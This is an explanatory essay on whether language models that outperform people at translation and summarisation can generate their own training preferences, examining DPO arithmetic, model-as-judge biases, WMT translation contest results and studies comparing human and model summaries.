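# Can language models that outdo people at translation and summarisation supply their own training preferences?

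## What would it mean for a model to supply its own training preferences?

Large language models now do both translation and summarisation, two long-standing tasks in computing. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far, and writes by picking one word after another. Developers adjust those probabilities by training. For these two tasks, the training material has traditionally come from people, who wrote translations and summaries for the model to imitate and marked the better output in each pair they were shown.

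Once a model writes better than the people who supplied its examples, training it to imitate them seems likely to make it worse, so it seems natural to let models write the examples and choose between them. Whether that can work depends on which parts of the training process the model takes over.

### Training by imitation and by comparison

A translation or summary that serves as the target in training, or as the standard in evaluation, goes by the name of a reference. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce references. Write $x$ for the source text, $y$ for the reference, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that reference. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, is

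$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Because the model writes word by word, the log-probability of a whole translation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a word at 0.1 adds about 2.3.

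This formula has no term for quality. If the translator left out a clause, the model lowers its loss by leaving it out too. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, conclude that imitation caps a model at the quality of its training data. "Caps" may be a little strong, since a model trained on many translators can average out the mistakes peculiar to one of them, but nothing in the loss rewards improving on the references.

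Comparison works from preference pairs: two outputs for the same input, one marked as preferred (the winner, $y_w$) and one as dispreferred (the loser, $y_l$). Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert writing, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. To turn choices into something a model can learn from, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each output a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

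$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The formula leaves room for a judge who wavers. It leaves none for a panel that consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which raters with different tastes can easily do.

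The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model that predicts the scores, and then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the older objective has a known best solution: the starting model's probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Solving that expression for the score gives

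$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the output's log-ratio, that is, the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model.

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible output. But it depends only on the input, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same input, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs and two sets of probabilities. Let $h_w$ be the winner's log-ratio and $h_l$ the loser's. Then

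$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,(h_w - h_l),$$

where the average runs over all the pairs and $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the winner.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the winner's log-probability by 2 over the starting model, making it about seven times as likely, and lowered the loser's by 1, making it a bit over a third as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, the loss is about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has moved some way in the intended direction.

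Log-ratios of −1 for the winner and −4 for the loser also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.55, so training can reach the same result while making the winner less likely than it was at the start. Labels matter even more, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model's current ordering disagrees with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The weight in the example is 0.43. If the labels were wrongly swapped, the margin would be −0.3, the loss 0.85 and the weight 0.57. A pair that the model already orders correctly therefore gets more weight with a wrong label than with the right one. The formula is the same whether a professional translator, an automatic metric or the model itself assigned the labels.

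### Four jobs that people have done

Behind a trained translation or summarisation model lie four pieces of human work:

- writing the target that the model imitates;
- producing the candidates that go into a pair;
- judging which candidate is better;
- checking, at the end, whether the trained model has improved.

A judge here is whatever does the third of these jobs, whether a person, a learned metric, another model or the model in training. Developers can give any one job to a model and leave the rest to people. Two experiments in the DPO paper divide the jobs differently. One trained a model to summarise posts from the forum Reddit, and the other trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone.

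| Job | Reddit summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the target | People | People |
| Producing the candidates | A model | A model |
| Judging the pairs | People | A sentiment classifier |
| Final check | GPT-4, with a separate study of how far people agree with it | The sentiment classifier |

The classifier could act as both judge and final check on the film reviews because the researchers had defined a good continuation as one that the classifier scores as positive. Translation and summarisation have no such definition. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good summary, and that decision is separate from writing a summary or picking out a good one.

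In the Reddit experiment, for example, Rafailov and colleagues first asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which of two summaries better captured the important information in the post. It picked longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. When they added conciseness to the question, the DPO model's win rate against a model trained by the older reinforcement-learning method rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% that human raters gave it. GPT-4 was now judging the same summaries by a different standard, which the researchers had chosen because it brought the results closer to other people's choices.

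People and models can also divide the work in other ways. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) kept human labels only for harmful responses and had the model generate the responses to set against them. A Google project described in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to choose between summaries during training, while human labellers still made the final comparison. In self-rewarding training, one model both produces and grades the candidates. So "a model supplies its own preferences" can mean anything from a model writing some of the preferred responses to a loop in which no person does any of the four jobs.

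### The argument for handing them over

In their survey, Wang and colleagues introduce three training methods that they say share the "common premise" that language models have surpassed people at tasks such as translation and summarisation. They conclude that developers do better to treat model output as the desired response than to rely on human-labelled data. They cite no study for the premise at that point, and elsewhere they credit the idea only to "some researchers". In a later revision, they keep the argument but say that models "often" surpass people.

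Of the three methods, only Xu and colleagues' is based on model outputs that beat human references, and only for translation. None of the three deals with summarisation. Duan and colleagues discard human-preferred responses because they are noisy. In the data they examined, the preferred responses were barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. Their method does rely on the model to write helpful answers, but these need only be good enough to stand in for a noisy label, which is a much lower bar than outdoing a translator. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) is about unlearning, which means making a model forget specified training data, and its loss leaves out the preferred response altogether.

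For summarisation, the claim is older than the survey. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) reported that human evaluators rated summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as more fluent and more factual than human-written references, and concluded that earlier approaches had lost much of their point. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general claim that as models approach human level in a domain, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve them. The survey says that models have overtaken people as writers, while Yang and colleagues suggest that people may also stop being useful as judges. The second claim is stronger because a reader who could not have written the better of two translations may still be able to recognise it.

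Spelled out, the case for letting a model supply its own preferences rests on four premises:

1. Model outputs now beat human references.
2. Training a model towards the better output makes it a better model.
3. A model or metric can tell which output is better.
4. Something independent of that judge can confirm the gain.

"Beat", in the first of these, needs a checkable definition. A model exceeds human level when specified raters score its outputs above those of specified human writers on specified texts, and the claim holds only for those raters, writers and texts. In the DPO paper, a six-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with the dataset's human-written summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the same model won 36%. It had not trained on news, so the lower figure is weak evidence about what models in general can do, but it does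 show that the 61% can't support a general claim that this model summarises better than people. GPT-4 was the rater in both cases. The study's human raters compared model summaries only with other model summaries, not with the human-written ones.

A favourable average is also not enough to justify discarding the references. At a win rate of 61%, replacing every human summary with the model's would, by GPT-4's verdicts, discard a human summary that was at least as good in 39% of cases.

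Premise 2 holds only if the better output contains something the model does not already do reliably and the training method passes that on. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned their summarisation model on the winning summaries alone, it did not improve significantly. DPO, which also uses the losing summaries, did improve it, so the model seems to have learned mostly from the contrast between the two. But the gap between their probabilities can widen while the winner becomes less likely, as the arithmetic above shows, so a falling loss is not enough to show that the writing has improved. The possible drop in the winner's probability is one reason to add an imitation term for it, as Xu and colleagues do.

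The argument depends mostly on the premise about judging. A judge has to get individual pairs right, specifically the kind that training will present, and those are hard. In the DPO paper's human study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of verdicts when one summary came from a clearly weaker system, and people agreed with each other on 87%. When both summaries came from strong systems, the figures fell to 67% and 65%. GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person in both cases, which is encouraging, but in the second case neither was very good. As a model improves, more of its candidate pairs will resemble the second case.

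A model that writes better than people does not necessarily judge text better than they do. Suppose a model's translations beat the human reference 80% of the time. A judge that always picks the model's version, without reading either, will be right on 80% of those pairs. Given two translations by the model, the same judge has no basis for choosing. To supply its own training preferences, a model must rank its own texts against each other, and its win rate against human texts contains no information about how to do that.

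There is some direct evidence that a model can outdo people at writing summaries without matching them at judging summaries. *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation* (2023) trained automatic evaluators on SummEval, a benchmark of rated summaries, and found that labels from a language model produced a worse evaluator than a comparable number of human labels. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, language models from the same year outscored human reference summaries. The texts and set-ups differ, and models have improved a great deal since, so this shows only that better writing did not automatically bring better judging.

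The survey's "consequently" also overstates the dependence in the other direction. With a reliable judge, nobody would need to know whether models beat people on average, because the human reference could be included among the candidates and the judge would choose it whenever it was the best.

The remaining problem is confirming that the training worked. The 61% result on Reddit posts is informative because people chose the preferred summaries used in training and GPT-4 only judged the results afterwards. If GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred summaries, the figure would partly have measured how closely the trained model had come to match GPT-4's choices, including its bias towards long summaries. Using a different model for the final check may not help much. Wang and colleagues note that language models used as evaluators tend to favour wordy responses even when the extra words add no information,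 and a second model with the same bias as the first will approve the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues want to automate this job too. In their framework, people only start the system, and an "autonomous evaluation" layer then monitors its progress. Their definition of self-improvement still allows outside components such as teacher models and verifiers, as long as no person has to step in while the loop runs. A loop with such components could satisfy the fourth premise, but only if they make different errors from the judge.

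## Do models translate better than people?

In many language pairs, the best models now score higher than professional translators on the same texts, but in others they still fall well short. Most of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose annual contest includes human translations alongside machine ones. The contest is public, so the texts, translators and raters behind each result are known.

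### How the contest works

The organisers look for texts too recent for the models to have seen in training. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 collection, which included news articles from that February, threads from the social network Mastodon, YouTube clips and two chapters of an amateur story. For news, speech and social media, the organisers also used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how hard each document would be for machines to translate. They kept the hardest documents, which puts machines at a slight disadvantage in the test.

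Professional translators write the references, and professional annotators rate them alongside the machine outputs. For most language pairs, the annotators use error span annotation (ESA). They highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. They choose the score by judgement rather than calculating it from the highlights.

The alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which the organisers used in 2025 for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The annotator also assigns each error to a category, such as mistranslation or style, and the score is a weighted count of the errors. One common weighting deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, so a passage with two minor errors and one major error loses 7 points.

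Ranking entries by average score puts them in order even when the differences are due to chance. The organisers therefore use statistical tests to divide the entries into clusters, and the order within a cluster means little. If the human translation is in the top cluster, no machine did reliably better, though several may have done just as well.

### The 2025 results

Professional human translations reached the top cluster in 6 of the 15 language pairs that Kocmi and colleagues report on. In the other 9, at least one machine system was reliably better than the professional translator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, was the best machine system in 14 of 16 pairs and matched or beat the human translation in 10.

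The Gemini result is stronger evidence than the cluster count. The cluster count compares one human translation with the best of 60 systems, some of which could come out ahead partly by chance, whereas chance can't explain why Gemini led almost everywhere.

The results varied widely between languages. From English into Russian, annotators scored the human translation 70.5 on average and Gemini's 83.4. From English into Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini's 77.6. Different people rated the two languages, so scores are not strictly comparable between them. Still, the human score differs by 17 points between the two pairs and Gemini's by only 6, which suggests that the outcome depended at least as much on the human translation as on the model. In Maasai, an East African language with little written text for models to learn from, nearly every system failed, so the premise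 that models beat people is false there.

Machines had the most trouble with speech, probably because they worked from automatic transcripts full of recognition errors. The translators working from Czech first corrected the transcripts against the videos, so some of the human lead on speech may reflect better information about what the speaker had said.

All these figures rest on human ratings, which matters because automatic rankings can differ from them. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower.

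### Human translations came first in 2026

The organisers changed their method in two ways for 2026, and both are named in the findings paper's subtitle, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. "Contrastive" means that annotators see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, which also gives annotators a description of each score band. A score of 85 or more means that the translation conveys the complete meaning in perfectly natural language, and a score between 45 and 60 means that it is usable only after substantial revision.

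In a dynamic evaluation, the strongest systems get the most ratings. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, recommend a warm-up round in which annotators rate every system on the same texts. After that, a program picks the next system to rate with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader gets about ten times as many further ratings as the system in tenth place. This method needs fewer ratings to rank the top systems when they are close in quality. But annotators end up rating different systems on different texts, so a plain average favours whichever system was given easier texts.

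The human translations changed as well. In its plans for the contest, WMT (2026) gave translators a new brief, encouraged them to post-edit (correct a machine draft), and left many language pairs without any human reference. The 2026 ratings therefore cover both post-edited human translations and ones written from scratch.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the rankings from the released ratings for sixteen language pairs, six of which had human translations. Translation from scratch came first of 44 entries. Post-editing came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. Counting by document gives far more weight to spoken clips, on which post-editors did well, because each clip is a single passage while a software document can contain dozens.

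The evidence for human translators' apparent recovery, and for the odd result that correcting a draft seemed to produce worse text than translating from scratch, is weaker when the comparison is limited to the same texts. Kanojia and colleagues entered the contest with translations assembled from the outputs of seven models, and compared them with the human translations on passages where annotators had rated both.

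| | Written from scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of 44, by passage | 1st | 8th |
| Rank of 44, by document | 1st | 2nd |
| Human score on shared passages | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| Machine-built entry on the same passages | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| Human lead by passage | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Human lead by document | 11.3 | 12.7 |

The machine-built entry scored 3.3 points lower on the passages it shared with the post-editors, so the post-editors probably had harder passages. When each is compared with the machine-built entry, the two kinds of human translation are practically level, and most of the gap between first and eighth place disappears.

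The same entry allows an indirect comparison between the human translators and the strongest models, because Kanojia and colleagues also report how far it fell behind six leading systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Averaged over the six language pairs with human translations, it trailed those systems by 5.7 points when scored by passage, the same as the human lead, and by 9.1 points when scored by document, somewhat less than the human lead. This calculation is rough, because the passages in the two comparisons are not identical and some pairs have few ratings. It suggests that translators and the best models were about level in 2026, with people perhaps slightly ahead on spoken material. First place in the overall table is weaker evidence than it sounds, and Kanojia and colleagues treat positions in it as descriptive only.

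Translators working from scratch beat the machine-built entry by 14.3 points on spoken clips and by 3.6 on everything else. Annotators judged the spoken clips against the video, while the models behind the entry had only an automatic transcript and, in some versions, a written description of the scenes. There was no statistically significant difference between the entry and the translators working from scratch on software texts, or between the entry and the post-editors on news.

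Human translations did better than in 2025, but the ratings can't show why, because the language pairs, the translators' brief and the rating method all changed at once. The texts may also have been harder. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people rate one unchanged system on both the 2024 and the 2026 texts, and the share of passages with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%. The paper comes from Cohere, which sells translation models, and the annotators differed slightly between the two years. In Korean, the share fell from 29.9% to 19.3%. On balance, though, the paper supports the idea that a model can look better than people on one year's texts and no better on harder ones.

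The models have also moved on. Entries for 2026 closed in early July, so the results say nothing about models released since then.

### Errors in the references

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses WMT's older MQM ratings, from the 2022 to 2024 campaigns, to show where human references ranked among the rated entries as machine translation improved. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The language pairs changed over those years, but English–German was included in all of them. Its references came first and third in 2022, first in 2023, and sixth and ninth in 2024.

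Annotators also found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. This share is a poor guide to whether machines did better, because annotators are stricter in some campaigns than in others and the machine outputs contain errors too. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86% of its passages and still ranked first, while the English–Spanish reference of 2024 had errors in only 19% and ranked eighth of fifteen.

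Many automatic metrics score a translation by comparing it with a reference, so a bad reference can distort the score. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues kept the translation fixed and damaged the reference in seven ways, such as reversing letters, adding a sentence, flipping a negation or swapping names. They counted how often a metric gave the translation a higher score with the damaged reference than with the clean one. For the two best metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, this happened in 7% to 8% of cases on average. Both still handled some gross errors poorly. For example, when the researchers replaced the reference with a translation into a different language, MetricX's score changed by less than one point on its 25-point scale.

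Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects swapped names, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. xCOMET and MetricX went wrong on only about a quarter of those cases. chrF, a simpler metric that counts shared strings of characters, gave the damaged reference the higher score in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points out of 100. That result looks suspicious, because changing a few names can't bring a reference that much closer to the wording of a translation. The damaged references almost certainly differed from the clean ones in other ways too. If so, this part of the test does not isolate the effect of swapping names.

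The experiment also leaves open whether metrics detected that machines had overtaken the references, because all the damage was artificial. The 2026 contest provides a more direct check on one automatic judge. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to score translations without a reference. It gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3. Human annotators saw almost no difference when the two were compared on the same texts. One explanation in the paper is that such a judge accepts translations that follow the structure of the source, as corrected machine output does, and marks down the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. The human ratings point towards that explanation. If it is right, the same judge would also underrate human references when comparing them with machine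 output.

### Does the comparison treat translators fairly?

A reference is one translator's work on one job, usually done under time pressure, and some references are poor. In 2023 the Chinese–English reference came twelfth of sixteen, while the English–German and Hebrew–English references came first. The Chinese–English reference was probably weak, since machines are unlikely to have far surpassed people in only one of these three pairs. In 2024 two English–German references for the same texts also ranked three places apart. A result such as the one for Russian in 2025 therefore can't show that Gemini translates better than a careful expert with enough time.

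But this objection matters much less for training, because developers train on the references they have, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to be more careful than the ones WMT commissions. A model that translates better than ordinary professionals has little to gain from imitating more of their work, though it may still be able to learn from the best translators.

The annotators' taste is a more serious worry. An annotator who sees a single translation may mark an unexpected but legitimate choice as an error, and human translators probably make more of those choices than machines do. Zouhar and colleagues' work on side-by-side rating contains some evidence. Professional translators rated ten English–Japanese translations from the 2025 contest, nine by machines and one by a person. When they saw one translation at a time, the human version scored 75.5 and came fifth, 4.9 points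 behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they saw three at a time, it scored 81.3 and came third, 1.9 points behind. Every translation's score rose, but the human one gained more than any other leading entry.

Seeing the alternatives may make annotators more tolerant of free translation. The result covers only 97 passages, so it is suggestive at best. Still, it raises the possibility that the 2025 contest, which did not yet use this method, somewhat underrated the human translators. Correcting for this would not reverse the Russian result, where the gap was almost 13 points.

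Error marking also works less well for literary texts, because it records a translation's faults but not its strengths. An annotator will find little to highlight in a correct but flat rendering of a joke. According to Kim and colleagues, annotators almost never class a style problem as major, so under the weighting above, five stiff phrases lower the score only as much as one serious mistranslation. ESA's overall score can take more account of style, and the descriptions annotators now use reserve the top band for perfectly natural language. But annotators still judge passages of roughly a hundred words, and a narrator's voice may only come through over a chapter or a whole book.

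In 2025, literary texts were the easiest for the machines to translate. But the English material in that category was a single piece of amateur fiction, so the result is very weak evidence of how models would do with a demanding novel.

Finally, annotators disagree with each other. In the English–Japanese experiment, two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, depending on how many translations they saw at once, and the same annotator scoring a translation twice differed by 8 to 14. Averaging cancels out much of this noise. With roughly 200 ratings per system, and if the errors are independent, the difference between two systems is uncertain by about 1.5 points. That is enough to make Gemini's 1.9-point lead over the human translation inconclusive, but far too little to explain a gap of 10 points or more.

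Differences in strictness between annotators don't explain the human lead in the 2026 ratings. The human translation from scratch led the machine-built entry by 6.4 points when the same person scored both, and by 5.3 points when different people did.

Disagreement matters much more for individual judgements than for rankings, because a ranking can average over hundreds of ratings while a preference pair often has only one. If two translations of a sentence are really five points apart, a single annotator will often pick the wrong one. This limits how far people can supervise models at this level.

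## Do models summarise better than people?

Since the early 2020s, models have matched or beaten the available human summaries of short news articles and forum posts. For long and specialised documents, people wrote clearly better summaries in the broadest recent comparison. That comparison used models from 2026, which are far stronger than the earlier models, so the reversal must come from the texts, the human summaries or how raters judged them.

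### The early wins

GPT-4 judged that the DPO paper's model beat human summaries of Reddit posts, but an older experiment on such posts used human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI on people's choices between pairs of summaries, using the two-stage method that DPO later simplified. About 70% of the time, labellers preferred the larger model's summary to the one written by the post's own author. The model's summaries were longer, which labellers tended to like, and correcting for length lowered the figure to about 65%. Labellers gave 45% of the model's summaries the top mark of 7, compared with 23% of those by the posts' authors.

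The model had an advantage here that has little to do with writing skill. It learned from the choices of labellers whom the researchers had trained to follow a detailed brief, while the Reddit users had no brief and were writing a quick line for other forum users.

*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* extended the comparison to five tasks: single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues, computer code, and English news summarised in Chinese. For each task, two graduate students compared summaries of 50 texts and picked the better one overall. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the human references on all five. For the Chinese task, though, the researchers made the references by running English summaries through Google Translate and having a linguistics student correct the output.

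A similar result for scientific papers is weaker than it looks. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), model summaries took 83% of the votes for best summary. But each rater chose from one human summary and two model summaries, so picking at random would have given the models 67%. The raters also had only the paper's abstract to go by, so they could not reward a point that a human reader had found deeper in the paper. The researchers decline to claim that the model summaries are superior.

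### Scraped references are a low bar

Most of the human summaries in these comparisons were not written as summaries of the text the model received. CNN/DailyMail, the standard news dataset, uses the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites publish with their articles. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave these highlights an average score of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 6.23 to the article's first three sentences, copied word for word. The copied summaries were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, at 5.68.

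The researchers then read the 20 of 143 comparisons in which the highlights had lost badly. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because the editor could assume that readers had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10, the highlights contained information that was not in the article.

XSum, another common dataset, has a worse version of the same problem. Its references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, and the dataset's makers removed those sentences from the articles, so any name or figure that appeared only in the opening looks invented. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) reproduces a count of 500 XSum references, in which 23% were faithful to the article and 73% contained something absent from it.

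In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found that crowd workers judged 37% of XSum references and 84% of CNN/DailyMail references to be faithful, compared with 97% and 99% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model of the time. When the researchers put five XSum references into the model's prompt as examples, its faithfulness on that dataset fell from 97% to 77%.

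The researchers also commissioned better human summaries. Freelance writers summarised 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, for $4 an article, and the researchers adjusted the model's instructions so that its summaries were the same length. Six annotators then compared the two without knowing which was which. Overall, the annotators were evenly split.

Some annotators consistently preferred the freelancers' summaries and others the model's, so the even split doesn't mean that the summaries were hard to tell apart. Because of these opposing preferences, annotators' agreement on overall preference was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The freelancers paraphrased, while the model copied long stretches of the article. One annotator, who had also been one of the writers, paraphrased heavily when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, so how someone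 writes can be a poor guide to what they will choose as a reader.

The low quality of scraped reference summaries strengthens the case for replacing them in training, but it does not show that models summarise better than people who are trying to write a good summary. A model trained on bad references can still write better summaries than the references, because training can average out their individual faults. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave 5.92 to summaries from T5, a Google model trained on the CNN/DailyMail highlights, and 5.54 to the highlights themselves, which were almost the same length.

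### Novels, laws and research papers

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used much harder material in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. For each of 1,820 texts, three raters saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order. The raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

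Human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human writers on coherence. Most of the differences in conciseness were not statistically significant. The human summaries were also shorter than the models', so a preference for longer summaries can't explain why they ranked higher.

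The original references were public, so the models might have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues therefore recruited 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools, using the same instructions as the models. The table shows the human lead over the average of the five models on the texts used for this check.

| Source text | Original reference | Informativeness: original / new | Faithfulness: original / new |
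|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.34 / 0.38 |
| Research papers | News articles for general readers | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.37 / 0.45 |
| Several news reports of one event | Combined summary | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.32 / 0.38 |
| Conference talks on video | Abstract of the paper | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| EU laws, in 24 languages | Official summaries | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.44 |

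Liu and colleagues take the wider gap for new summaries as a sign that the models had seen some of the old ones. The differences are small, with only 24 texts per dataset, and a simpler explanation is that the new writers were following the instructions the raters had in mind, while the original reference writers were not. The more important result is that people kept their lead. The new writers were crowd workers with two hours per text, not lawyers or science journalists, so the lead does not depend on exceptional writers. However, they could look things up in reference works, while the models had only the source.

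Changing the prompt made little difference. Asking the models to list the main claims before writing lowered the human win rate on informativeness from 71% to 66%, and asking them to check and revise a draft lowered the human win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 64%.

The raters agreed with each other far more than Zhang and colleagues' annotators did, with agreement of at least 0.70 on every quality, but Liu and colleagues had selected them for agreement. They kept the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores tracked those of five experts, and later dropped raters who drifted from the rest. The results therefore describe what those experts would value, which may be a sensible standard for summaries of EU law but does not represent readers in general.

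The novels are a more awkward problem because they can exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. To read one that long in two hours, a writer would have to get through more than 800 characters a minute, with no time left to write. Raters had to judge six summaries against the same text. If writers and raters both skimmed, the informativeness scores for the longest novels may partly reflect how informative a summary sounds.

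The five models also rated the summaries, and ranked the human ones even higher than people did, with win rates of 70% to 95% when no model judged its own work. It is unclear how much this supports the human ratings. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that model judges agree with people most closely on linguistic quality, but the human summaries lead here on content. In Liu and colleagues' own check, though, most of the judges agreed with people more closely on informativeness than on any other measure.

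### Two ways of checking facts

Studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count as hallucinations, or unsupported claims. A source-only check accepts only claims that follow from the document being summarised. An external check also accepts claims that other reliable sources confirm.

Suppose a research paper reports that the drug semaglutide cut participants' weight by 12% over a year, and never mentions a brand name. Here are three possible summaries, each scored by the share of its claims that pass:

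| Summary | Source-only | External |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide cut weight by 12% over a year. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, cut weight by 12% over a year. | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Semaglutide, sold as Humira, cut weight by 12% over a year. | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Ozempic is a brand of semaglutide and Humira is a different drug, but the source-only check gives the helpful addition and the false one the same score. The external check distinguishes them, but it could pass a summary that misreports the paper's weight loss as 15% if a web search found another trial with that result.

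This distinction affects how to read the older evidence. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, annotators who counted anything unsupported by the source as a hallucination found 151 in the human summaries and 43 in GPT-4's. Going by the paper's percentages, about 107 of the human ones and 17 of GPT-4's were additions, and the other 44 and 26 contradicted the source. Additions therefore make up about five-sixths of the difference, and nobody checked how many of them were true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that over 90% of additions were false, but it studied early neural summarisers, and an editor who knows the story is much more likely to add something true.

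Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checkers with the source and the web as evidence, and again with the source alone. With the web included, human summaries scored higher than the models' on average, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the source alone, they still led by about 0.06 on four of the five datasets. The source-only check was fair for those four, because the models' instructions forbade outside information. On the fifth dataset, of research papers, human summaries scored 0.69, below all five models, which averaged 0.74. The check was less fair there, because journalists explaining a paper to the public add background, and the models' instructions also invited explanation of technical terms.

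The human recovery on research papers may be partly circular. The human-written references for these papers are published news articles, so a web search to check one of their claims can return the article itself as evidence. Liu and colleagues describe no step for removing such pages.

People aren't fully reliable at spotting errors either. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to summarise *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* itself and listed the mistakes they found in the summaries. One was Gemini's statement that letting models grade their own summaries mainly raises their scores for informativeness and faithfulness. That statement was half right, because in the paper's own figures the average shift was largest for faithfulness, at 0.14 points, and smallest for informativeness, at 0.06.

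### Overall preference, length and missing information

Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier results partly to raters who gave a single overall verdict and were swayed by fluent writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own win rates of 66% to 90% also come from an overall ranking. But their raters had just scored each summary on four separate qualities, which may have made them give content more weight.

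In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, clinicians compared 292 pairs of physician- and model-written summaries of hospital stays without knowing who had written which. Total scores did not differ, because the model's summaries were less complete but more concise. Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, so completeness and concision were not equally important to the people who would use the summaries.

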